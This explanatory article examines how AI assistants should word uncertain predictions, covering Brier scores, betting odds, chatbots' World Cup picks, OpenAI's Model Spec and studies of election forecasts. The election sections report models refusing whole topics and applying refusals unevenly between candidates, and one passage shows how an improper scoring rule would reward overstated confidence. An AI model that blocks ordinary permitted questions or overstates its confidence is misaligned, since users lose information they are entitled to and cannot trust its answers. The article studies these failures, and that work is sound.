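# How consumer AI assistants should communicate uncertainty when asked casual prediction questions

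## The question, the possible answers and how forecasts are scored

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude who will win a match or an election, or whether a share will rise. The question is often a single offhand line, such as "Who wins tonight?" Nobody knows, so the assistant has to express some doubt in its answer or decline to give one. Research on how to do this well comes from fields that mostly developed separately, including weather forecasting, the psychology of how people talk about chance, the study of betting odds, and the testing of language models, the systems behind the assistants.

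*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half said they use chatbots, and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results. A Pew Research Center chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 25% use them for fun or entertainment. Prediction questions could fall under both uses, and neither figure counts them separately.

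### One belief, five answers

Suppose Rovers host Albion in a league match tonight and, based on all its evidence, the assistant puts the chance of a Rovers win at 57%, a draw at 25% and an Albion win at 18%. It can express that belief in five forms.

| Form | Answer to "Who wins tonight?" |
|---|---|
| Point pick | "Rovers." |
| Hedge | "Probably Rovers, but I wouldn't count Albion out." |
| Probability forecast | "Rovers have about a 57% chance, a draw is 25%, Albion 18%." |
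| Quoted market price | "Bookmakers offer 1.70 on Rovers, which works out at about 57%." |
| Refusal | "I can't predict results, but kick-off is at eight and Rovers have won their last three." |

The point pick is the shortest answer and leaves out the most. "Rovers" is the right pick whether their chance of winning is 57%, 90%, or even 40%, if a draw and an Albion win are equally likely. A hedge expresses doubt without saying how much. A probability forecast gives the whole belief, but it commits the assistant to a number for which it may have no good grounds. Quoting a market passes on other people's forecast, which the asker can check, but it also brings betting into a conversation that may have had nothing to do with it. A refusal gives no view of the match, even if the assistant adds details about form and kick-off times. Real answers often combine these forms, as in "Rovers, about 57%",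 which gives both a pick and a probability.

Even the word "wins" needs a definition. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. For knockout matches, it asked separately for the result after 90 minutes and for the team that would advance, because a match can be level after 90 minutes and still send one team through. If an assistant gives a team a 57% chance of winning a knockout match without saying which of these it means, the number is ambiguous.

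The right form of answer depends on what the asker wants, which a one-line question seldom reveals. Someone making conversation wants an opinion to agree or argue with, and three percentages would be an odd reply. Someone looking for information wants to know who the favourite is, by how much, and perhaps who is injured. Someone making a decision needs to know how likely the outcome is.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses an umbrella to show why a probability can be more useful than a point pick. Suppose carrying the umbrella on a dry day causes someone 1 unit of annoyance, getting caught in the rain without it causes 3, and the other two outcomes cause none. If the chance of rain is *p*, carrying the umbrella causes 1 − *p* units of annoyance on average and leaving it at home causes 3*p*, so carrying it is better whenever *p* is above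 25%. The point pick "It'll stay dry" is reasonable at both a 5% and a 45% chance of rain, but this person should leave the umbrella at home in the first case and take it in the second. Someone who minds the rain less has a higher threshold. The assistant usually doesn't know how much each outcome would bother the asker, so it can't make the choice for them, but it can tell them the chance of rain.

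### Uncertainty in the world and in the speaker

An assistant may be unsure about tonight's football match because the result depends partly on luck, such as whether a shot hits the post. Even someone who knew everything about both teams would not know the result. The assistant may also lack information that other people have, such as the line-ups. Researchers call uncertainty from luck *aleatory* and uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a thesis on training language models to forecast, illustrates both with a die. A person can find out how many sides it has, but not which side a fair roll will bring up. A web search can find the line-ups, but the result will still depend partly on luck.

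Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) argue in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* that English speakers mark the difference in their wording. They claim that "I'm 75% sure Team A will win" draws attention to what the speaker knows, while "I think there's a 75% chance that Team A will win" draws attention to randomness in the event. To test this, they collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from the *New York Times* of 2008 and 2009 and sorted them into confidence wording ("sure", "confident", "certain") and likelihood wording ("chance", "likely", "probability"). Writers and the people they quoted used likelihood wording for 71% of statements about future events, compared with 45% for past events and 46% for present ones. The wording also varied with the basis of the prediction. Likelihood wording appeared in 94% of statements based on calculation or logic, but in only 51% of those that were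 based on intuition or gave no source.

Ülkümen and colleagues point out that a football match is a mixture, because the strength of the teams is partly knowable and the performance on the night is partly random. Even so, the distinction seems to suggest how assistants should word their answers. If the assistant has the odds and the team news and the match remains open, "Rovers have about a 57% chance" correctly attributes the doubt to the match. If the assistant hasn't looked anything up, it should say so ("I haven't seen tonight's line-ups") and offer to search if it can. A bare "I'm not sure" could mean either, so the asker can't tell whether a better-informed source would do any better.

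The evidence for this rule comes from what people say about other people. Ülkümen and colleagues deliberately excluded statements from machines or prediction algorithms, so their newspaper study can't show whether readers interpret "I'm 57% sure" the same way from a chatbot as from a friend.

Researchers also disagree about what the pronoun in a statement of uncertainty signals. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *“I am uncertain” vs “It is uncertain”*, found that listeners judged experts more knowledgeable when they used the "I am" form rather than the "It is" form, and that the pattern reversed for lay speakers. They interpret the pronoun as a sign of where the uncertainty lies, while Fox and Ülkümen interpret it as a sign of how subjective the statement is. Since it isn't clear whether users hear an assistant as an expert or a layperson, this is a weak basis for choosing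 its pronouns.

### Calibrated forecasts and informative ones

One match can't show whether 57% was a good forecast, because 57% is compatible with Rovers winning or not winning. Judging the number takes many forecasts, and the usual first test is calibration. Höltgen calls forecasts for a set of events calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. A hundred forecasts of 60% add up to 60, so about 60 of those events should occur. The common, stricter version applies the test separately at each probability level, so events given a 90% chance should happen about 90% of the time. This matters because errors can cancel in the overall sum. An assistant that overrates strong favourites and underrates outsiders may still get the total right, even though its forecasts for both groups are wrong.

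It takes a fair number of forecasts to identify a bad forecaster. Höltgen considers one whose probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average over a large population of questions. The error would look smaller than 5 points in at most about 0.4% of random samples of 500 questions. For samples of 200, that bound rises to about 10%. A user who remembers three answers, whether all right or all wrong, has therefore learned very little about calibration.

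Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the standard example of a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster is calibrated but tells people almost nothing about any particular day.

The umbrella example shows how much this matters. Suppose 30 of 100 days are wet. Under the constant 30% forecast, the person with the 25% threshold carries the umbrella every day and loses 1 unit on each of the 70 dry days, 70 in all. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 turn out wet. The person then carries the umbrella on 40 days, 16 of them dry, and gets caught in the rain 6 times at 3 units each, for a total loss of 34. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second cuts the loss by about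 half. Statisticians call this extra quality *sharpness* or *refinement*. In football, an assistant that gave every home side the league's average rate of home wins could be calibrated over a season but would be useless to someone asking about Rovers.

Calibration is also a reason to distinguish a probability from an assistant's stated confidence. Schröder and colleagues asked their models for the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win, and for an overall confidence from 0 to 1. In the group of forecasts with the lowest relative confidence, the outcome that the model rated most likely happened 49.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% in the highest group. Higher confidence therefore went with better forecasts, but a confidence of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance, and an assistant that presents one as the other misleads the user.

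### From betting odds to probabilities

Betting odds contain much of the public information about tonight's match, but converting them to probabilities takes two steps of arithmetic. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) explains that decimal odds are the number by which a winning stake is multiplied, so a £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20 if it wins. The implied probability is 1 divided by the odds.

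Say a bookmaker offers 1.70 on Rovers, 3.80 on the draw and 5.50 on Albion.

| Outcome | Odds | 1 ÷ odds | After removing the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers win | 1.70 | 58.8% | 57% |
| Draw | 3.80 | 26.3% | 25% |
| Albion win | 5.50 | 18.2% | 18% |
| Sum | | 103.3% | 100% |

Exactly one of the three outcomes will happen, so their true probabilities must add up to 100%. The extra 3.3 points are the bookmaker's margin, or *overround*. The usual way to remove it is to divide each figure by the sum, so 58.8 ÷ 103.3 gives about 57%. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) sets out this method as a formula. An assistant that skips this step and reports 58.8% overstates the probability, because that figure still includes part of the margin. Prediction market prices are easier to convert. A contract pays 100 cents if the event happens, so a price of 57 cents implies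 a probability of roughly 57%.

Dividing by the sum assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stake on every outcome, about 3% here. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi tested that assumption in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), using 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers, and it failed for all five. Bettors lose less on favourites than on outsiders, which is called the *favourite-longshot bias*, so dividing by the sum makes favourites' estimated chances slightly too low. One correction is to raise the inverse of each outcome's odds to a power before dividing by the sum. The best-fitting power ranged from 1.06 to 1.15 depending on the bookmaker. With a power of 1.10, tonight's chances become 59%, 24% and 16%.

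The correction hardly matters for a casual answer, so somebody answering "Who wins tonight?" can divide by the sum and say "a bit under 60%". This simple method had the worst accuracy of the five odds-only methods that Goto and colleagues compared, at every bookmaker, but the gap to the best one was never more than 0.0013 on scores of around 1.005. It also matched the actual number of draws well, whereas the methods that adjust for the bias tended to predict too few. Somebody building a betting model should still care about these differences.

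### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, or assistants, it helps to have one number that takes in both calibration and sharpness. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau at a time when meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast. For a question with several outcomes, take the probability given to each outcome, subtract 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others, square the differences and add them up:

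BS = Σ (*p* − *y*)²

If Rovers win, the forecast of 57/25/18 scores (0.57 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.18², or about 0.28. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for full certainty in something that doesn't happen, so lower is better. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores 2/3 whatever happens.

| Forecast (Rovers/draw/Albion) | Rovers win | Draw | Albion win | Average if the chances really are 57/25/18 |
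|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57/25/18 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 80/12/8 | 0.06 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Suppose the assistant believes the chances are 57/25/18 but states an 80% chance that Rovers will win. Its score is better when Rovers win, but so much worse when they don't that its average is barely better than if it had given each outcome one third. Both forecasts score worse on average than the honest one. The average penalty for any forecast equals the honest forecast's average penalty plus the sum of the squared differences between the stated and believed chances, so changing any of the numbers, up or down, adds to the penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

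Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a judge penalised the absolute gap between forecast and result instead of its square. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would teach an assistant to overstate its confidence.

A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts on average, but an honest forecast can still score worse than a reckless one on a single event. Levy uses the die example again to show this. The correct probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, a reckless forecast of 100% scores better.

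In Schröder and colleagues' comparison of football forecasts, the seven models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 a day before kick-off. Bookmakers' closing odds, with the margin removed, averaged 0.498, and the best model's forecasts two hours before kick-off averaged 0.497. A forecaster who knew nothing would score about 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for the best forecasts in that comparison. Nobody gets near zero, and much of the remaining error is presumably due to luck in the game.

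Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers, including Levy, square only the error on "yes". This gives a scale from 0 to 1 and half the score of the formula above, whose scale runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

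## What assistants answer today and what their makers ask of them

Researchers who score forecasts usually tell a model exactly what to return, such as three probabilities for a football match. People using ChatGPT or Gemini just ask who will win, and the assistant chooses the form of the answer. During the 2026 World Cup, several journalists asked well-known chatbots this question and printed parts of the replies.

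### Who will win the World Cup?

Paul (2026), in *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, asked four assistants a few days into the tournament, "Who will win FIFA World Cup 2026? (maximum probability)". All four named Spain.

| Assistant | Part of the answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "the consensus favourite is clearly: Spain national team" |
| Gemini | "neck-and-neck with France at the absolute top" |
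| Claude | "there's still enormous uncertainty ahead" |
| Microsoft Copilot | "no single overwhelming favourite", then Spain at a "16-17% chance" |

None of the assistants refused to answer. Only Copilot gave a number for Spain's chance, and it cited betting markets and prediction models, including simulations by the sports data company Opta that had Spain at 16.1%. Claude named Spain and hedged. ChatGPT used "clearly" to describe Spain as the favourite, which was fair, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Spain would probably win, when a 16% chance means it probably would not.

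Shortly before the tournament, the technology site Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine, which team would win and why. In *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to predict the 2026 World Cup* (2026), all three chose Spain and put France second. Gemini mentioned that Spain had won just over 16% of Opta's 10,000 simulated tournaments. ChatGPT gave no percentage but listed four reasons, including that forecasting models and sportsbooks favored Spain. Perplexity called Spain "my best guess, not a certainty".

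Some of these answers replace the question with an easier one. Nobody could know in June who would win, but the favourite was easy to look up. Gemini's answer to Tom's Guide was that Spain was "the most likely team to win", which describes the forecasts that day. This is sensible because it gives the asker a name without promising a result. But it leaves out how strong a favourite Spain was, and with 48 teams in the competition, "most likely" can mean a much smaller chance than it would in a single match.

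SuperSport (2026) reports that when the news site Decrypt asked several assistants, ChatGPT and Claude picked Spain, while two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, picked Argentina. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, picked France. Analysts at Bank of America found that their Copilot favoured Spain and France equally, whereas Paul's Copilot had put Spain first.

One answer from Le Chat isn't enough to tell whether it is biased toward France. France was so close behind Spain in the forecasts that a model with no national bias could easily have named either team.

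The picks also changed over time. Tom's Guide repeated its test when eight teams were left. *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity who will win the World Cup* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity had switched to France while Gemini stayed with Spain. Perplexity cited bookmakers' odds and prediction markets, noted that France had outscored its opponents 14–2, and called France "a slight favorite rather than a heavy one". Changing the pick was reasonable given the new information. Spain won the tournament, so ChatGPT's pick was right in the earlier article and wrong in the later one.

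### What a correct pick at 16% is worth

If Spain's chance really was 16%, Spain was the right team to name, but the answer would still be wrong about five times in six. Because the World Cup is held every four years, someone who named a 16% favourite each time would be right about once every 25 years on average, however good their judgement.

Copilot's answer looks worse by its Brier score than it did in the headlines. On the question of whether Spain would win, scored from 0 (perfect) to 1, its forecast of 16% gets (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71, because Spain won. If Spain had lost, the same forecast would have scored about 0.03. A chatbot that said Spain was certain to win would have scored 0, just as the reckless forecast of a six does when the die lands on six.

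Spain's victory is still some evidence about the forecasters. A forecaster who knew nothing about football might give each of the 48 teams the same chance, about 2%. Spain's win was nearly eight times as probable under the 16% forecast, so it favours the forecaster who rated Spain highly. But anyone who had glanced at the betting odds could have beaten the ignorant forecaster. Against a serious rival who gave Spain 12%, the ratio is only 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

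Several correct picks also don't count as separate successes, because the assistants were largely repeating the same public forecasts and so were always likely to be right or wrong together. Gemini and Copilot both relied on Opta's simulations, Claude called Spain the bookmakers' pick, and ChatGPT referred to sportsbooks and forecasting models.

The press tests are also weak evidence of how assistants normally respond. The journalists printed one answer per assistant, though the same model can answer differently on a second try. Paul and Tom's Guide name the products but not the model versions or the settings, such as whether the assistant could draw on earlier chats. Paul's prompt included "(maximum probability)", which is close to a request for the favourite, so it is unsurprising that four assistants named it. The Tom's Guide prompt requested reasons, and the assistants listed them. Neither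 prompt is quite as offhand as "Who wins tonight?", and neither test shows how often an assistant would answer that question with a bare name, a percentage or a refusal. The tests do show that assistants from several companies will make a sports prediction on request, and that some add a number without being asked for one.

### Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT

In July 2026, ChatGPT's search results began showing percentage odds for World Cup matches from Kalshi, a US prediction market, under a deal with OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first deal with a regulated betting exchange and credits the *New York Times* with the original report.

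DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* (2026) reports the outlet's own check of the feature. Ordinary searches about the semi-final between France and Spain, including some made while logged out, returned a card labelled "Source: Kalshi" that gave France a 59% chance of advancing and Spain 41%. Spain advanced and went on to win the title, but these results don't show that the 59% was a bad estimate or that the chatbots that picked Spain in June had good reason to.

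Neither company announced the feature when OpenAI introduced it, and both declined to comment to the *New York Times*. OpenAI did describe it on a help page, where it told users, "This is for informational purposes only. You cannot place bets through ChatGPT". Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya puede predecir quién ganará el Mundial*, guesses that OpenAI kept quiet to avoid attention from regulators, who were already looking into prediction markets, but offers no direct evidence.

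Miranda also reports that when asked about baseball's All-Star Game or the NBA Summer League, ChatGPT showed no card and drew on betting websites instead. A user could therefore get a labelled market price for one sport and a written summary of bookmakers' views for another, without asking for either.

Unlike a chatbot's pick, the card shows how close the match is and names a source outside the assistant, both of which are useful for a casual question. But the label helps only people who know what Kalshi is. The Next Web found no Kalshi branding or outbound link on the card. That keeps users a step away from a betting site, but it also makes it harder for them to find out that the 59% comes from the price of a contract.

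Even the reports on the card differ over what "winning" a knockout match means. The Next Web puts France at roughly 60% "to beat Spain", while DeFi Rate describes the figure as the chance of advancing. DeFi Rate's reading must be right because the two teams' figures add up to 100%.

### OpenAI's rules for uncertain answers

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule a level of authority. Models must follow some rules no matter what anyone tells them. The weakest rules, called *guidelines*, are defaults that even hints in the conversation can override. The rules on expressing uncertainty and on being direct are both guidelines.

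These rules describe what a model should do, and actual answers can differ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models. It also lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty explicitly covers forecasts, listing predictions of future states as one type of uncertainty a model will meet. The model should mention its doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm, including financial loss. By that standard, the model should say more about its uncertainty to someone who is thinking of buying a share and asks whether it will rise than to someone chatting about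 tonight's match.

OpenAI mostly pushes its model to answer rather than refuse. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI wants the model to report the reasons people have suggested and add that neither company has confirmed them. It counts a reply as a violation if it says only that the matter is hard to say and all speculation. By analogy, "Football is unpredictable" would be a poor answer to "Who wins tonight?"

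Yet in one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, the assistant declines to predict. A user admits to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. The assistant's reply includes "I can't predict how she'll respond" and an offer to talk about rebuilding trust. OpenAI uses the example to rule out a comforting lie ("I'm sure she'll forgive you"), so it isn't a policy on forecasting. Still, it makes sense to treat this question differently from one about football. For a match, the model can find odds, team news and past results, but it has almost no information about the girlfriend beyond what the user typed.

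OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for facts that the model could check but is much less helpful for forecasts, because it doesn't measure how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

To see why that matters, suppose we give a confident right answer 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If the chance of being right is *p*, a confident answer earns 6*p* − 4 points on average and a hedged one earns 2*p* − 1. The model should then answer confidently when *p* is above 75%, hedge when it is between 50% and 75%, and give no answer when it is below 50%. It should therefore say "Probably Rovers" for Rovers at 57% and give no answer for Spain at 16%.

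If the penalty for a hedged wrong answer is reduced from 1 point to 0.1, the order of the five outcomes stays the same, but naming Spain with a hedge now scores slightly more on average than silence (0.16 − 0.084, or about 0.08). OpenAI's ranking is therefore compatible with both naming Spain and staying silent. It also can't classify "Spain, about 16%", since a probability between 0 and 100% is neither right nor wrong once the result is known. Assistants that name the favourite instead of the winner avoid this problem because they are answering a question of fact.

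### When to give a percentage

OpenAI gives clearer guidance on numbers. Its October 2025 Spec tells the model to express uncertainty in conversational language by default, and to use percentages only if a user or developer explicitly asks. When the model has a leading guess that could well be wrong, the suggested wordings include "I think" and "It might be". "It might be Spain" suits a 16% chance, but "I think Spain will win" sounds as if Spain is more likely than not to win.

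The printed ChatGPT answers about the World Cup fit this default, since they call Spain the favourite without giving a percentage. But they are only a few fragments, too little to show that the Spec was the reason.

It is less clear whether the default covers a number from another source. "I'm 57% sure" quantifies the model's own uncertainty, while "Bookmakers' odds imply about 57%" reports a fact about the betting market, and OpenAI wants the model to look up current facts when it can. The Spec also encourages approximate numbers in other settings. When asked how many piano tuners work in Chicago, its example of a good answer begins with "probably about 100" and then explains the estimate. A reader could fairly conclude either that "Rovers have about a 57% chance, going by the odds" is a good answer or that the model should give the figure only when asked.

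This rule doesn't cover the Kalshi card. OpenAI says in its account of the Spec that the document describes the model, not the whole product. ChatGPT could therefore follow a default against volunteering percentages in its own sentences while the product displayed 59% beside them, and the user would see a single answer that includes a percentage.

Avoiding percentages is a reasonable default for chat. It works less well for someone making a decision, like the person with the umbrella, who gets a number only by asking for one. People who ask a one-line question may not think to do so. OpenAI also advises being more explicit when more is at stake, which supports offering a number in such cases, but the default on percentages has no exception for high stakes.

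Another rule affects questions phrased as "Who do you think will win?" When a user asks for a take or an opinion, OpenAI wants the model to present its reply as subjective and not to express uncertainty about it. That suits a question about which team has the best kit, but a prediction will turn out true or false, even when the user asks for it as an opinion. The reply "Spain would be my pick" doesn't indicate how likely Spain is to win. OpenAI doesn't say which rule should apply to such predictions.

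The Spec gives firmer guidance on questions from fans. Under its rule against flattery, which only an explicit instruction can override, the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An Albion supporter who types "We're winning this tonight, right?" should therefore get the same 18% chance, or the same description of it in words, as a neutral fan.

### The October 2026 revision

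On 29 October 2026 OpenAI dropped much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. A one-line prediction question is a small example.

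*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty in the revised Model Spec now explicitly includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A new subsection also explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants. For example, "Who wins tonight?" probably calls for a percentage if the user has spent the past week comparing betting odds, but a pick may be enough if they have been joking about a rival club.

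The new text also bars the model from telling people what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. This allows the model to make a pick on request, but doesn't settle whether it should also give a probability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with guidelines still serving as weak defaults. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Forecasting could use a harder example than whether a model should call a 16% favourite certain to win, such as whether "Spain, but it's wide open" is a good enough answer when the model knows the 16% figure.

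Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For casual forecasts, a specific rule, such as the one on percentages, makes answers predictable and gives outsiders something to test, but it can work badly when the person asking has a decision to make. A model guided by character has more room to recognize such cases and give the number, but it is harder to hold to any particular form of answer.

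The 2025 text listed the rule on percentages under honesty, not style, so the rule may have survived when OpenAI dropped the style guidance. Anyone designing an assistant around it should still treat it as OpenAI's position in October 2025 and check the wording of the newer version.

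## Whether to decline election predictions

When journalists asked who would win the World Cup, every assistant they tested named a team. Two years earlier, many language models had declined to predict the winner of the US presidential election. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, compiled the largest record of how models handled such questions. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front. They put the resulting 12,000-plus prompts to 12 models nearly every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 and collected 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

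Many models refused to answer plain questions such as "Who will be the winner of the 2024 US presidential election?", presumably because of their safety training. When asked about vote shares by income on 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied, "I cannot predict future election results with any certainty". A day later it gave almost the same reply but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican.

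Cen and colleagues estimated refusal rates for a different set of questions, such as which candidate was the most honest or the most divisive. By their rough measure, models avoided naming a candidate more than 40% of the time for every trait. GPT-4 and two Claude models avoided it most often, and Perplexity least often. These rates don't show how often models declined to name a winner. The researchers also queried the models through developer interfaces (APIs), where safeguards can differ from those in the consumer apps.

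### Uneven refusals

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used the same collection to study the narrower question of what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they viewed each candidate favourably. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer for Kamala Harris, explaining that it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions", but gave figures for Donald Trump. A safeguard meant to keep the model neutral therefore led it to treat the two candidates differently. The researchers suggest that refusals may depend on the candidate or on details of the prompt.

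The models that did answer were often wrong. All nine that gave usable figures for Harris overestimated how many people viewed her favourably. Their median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Giving models web search did not consistently help. These results support refusing to make up a number, but the polls used to measure the errors were public, so a model could have quoted them instead.

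In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe asking the consumer versions of Gemini and ChatGPT in 2024 about the European Parliament and US presidential elections, in five languages. Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while ChatGPT answered most. The prompts were general election questions, so Gemini was blocking the whole subject, not just forecasts.

Microsoft's Copilot fell in between, and its behaviour depended on the language. In a larger automated test, it blocked 96% of English prompts about the US election but only 20% of German ones. When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, they discovered by chance that it blocked 30% of English prompts about the EU election, down from 90%. A user who got a refusal in spring could therefore have got an answer in autumn without being told that the rules had changed.

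### Predictions hidden in exit-poll answers

Many models that refused to name a winner still predicted how voters would answer an exit poll. Cen and colleagues used those predictions to work out which candidate each model implicitly expected voters to prefer.

They asked each model to predict the answers of four groups: all voters, Harris voters, Trump voters and Joe Biden voters, a group they kept after Biden withdrew. They then used another model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the percentages from the replies.

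The next step relies on the fact that the figure for all voters must be an average of the figures for the groups, weighted by each group's size. With only Harris and Trump voters, the equation is

*v* = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *t*

where *h*, *t* and *v* are the percentages of Harris voters, Trump voters and all voters who give a certain answer, and *w* is Harris's share of the vote. The model supplies the three percentages, so the researchers can solve for *w*. Some invented figures show how this works.

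| Exit-poll answer | Harris voters | Trump voters | All voters | Implied Harris share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime was the most important factor | 10% | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| Angry at the federal government | 20% | 60% | 42% | 45% |
| Life will be better for the next generation | 35% | 20% | 15% | No solution |

In the first row, 22% is closer to the Harris voters' 10% than to the Trump voters' 40%, so the model's answers imply that most voters are Harris voters. The second row implies a Trump lead. The third is impossible, because an average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it. GPT-4o made this mistake on the question about the next generation.

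The actual calculation used every possible answer to a question and every day up to the election. The researchers looked for the best-fitting weights that were zero or more and added up to 1, and dropped questions for which they found no solution.

With Biden left out, GPT-4o's answers to questions about issues tended to point to Harris, while its answers about the candidates, the working of the federal government and the next generation's prospects tended to point to Trump. This is probably because the model answered each prompt separately, without checking that its figures were consistent. The electorate implied by its answers seems to have changed with the topic. Cen and colleagues take the results as a sign that prompting can easily shape a model's "beliefs", though they add that the pattern may reflect something about voters' real attitudes.

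The arithmetic can also magnify small errors when the two candidates' voters answer similarly. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters will give a certain answer. If it predicts 42% for all voters, Harris's implied share is 50%. If it predicts 43%, her implied share drops to 25%.

It is therefore a stretch to say that GPT-4o had a hidden prediction that either candidate would win. The weights are also shares of the national vote, not chances of winning, and the Electoral College, where candidates win votes state by state, decides US presidential elections. The exercise does show that users can still get answers to related questions when the direct one is blocked, and that forecasts pieced together from those answers can be unreliable.

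### Before the November 2026 midterms

Two companies published seemingly contradictory results from newer models on the 2026 election for control of Congress. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that none of six consumer products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, would forecast a winner. Opper's *2026 midterm results* lists 23 responses from language models, each a vote for one of four possible outcomes.

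Neither result is as clear as it looks. Evertune, which sells marketing services for AI search, ran 63,000 prompts in July that it says covered the main voter issues and where the parties and two Georgia Senate candidates stood on them. None of those topics requires a forecast, and all three disclaimers it quotes were given to people asking whom to vote for.

Opper's format, in contrast, required a choice. GPT-5.1 wrote that it could not predict election results and that its vote was only a placeholder to fill the required field. Opper still counted it as one of three votes for Democrats to win both the House and the Senate. GPT-5.4 cast another of the three, but it had apparently picked the wrong option, because in its explanation it predicted a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. Only one of the three votes came with an argument for Democrats winning both chambers.

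A third test helps separate the possible explanations. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), a post on a partisan newsletter, describes asking ten chatbots in October who would win each chamber. Wheeler demanded a single answer and told them to read polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own forecasting model first. All ten picked the Democrats to win both chambers.

| Test | Date (2026) | Systems | Request | Result |
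|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opper | March | Models from many companies | Choose one of four outcomes | All chose, one under protest |
| Evertune | July | Six consumer products | Mostly issues and positions | Reports no forecasts |
| Wheeler | October | Ten chatbots | Read the sources, then give one answer | All named a winner |

The tests' different results most likely come from their prompts. Opper and Wheeler both pressed for a choice, while Evertune doesn't show that it asked for one. The date might also matter, since companies can change their safeguards without telling anyone, as Microsoft did. The choice of product can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity appear in both Evertune's test and Wheeler's. None of the three tests shows how often an ordinary user who typed "Who will win the midterms?" got a forecast.

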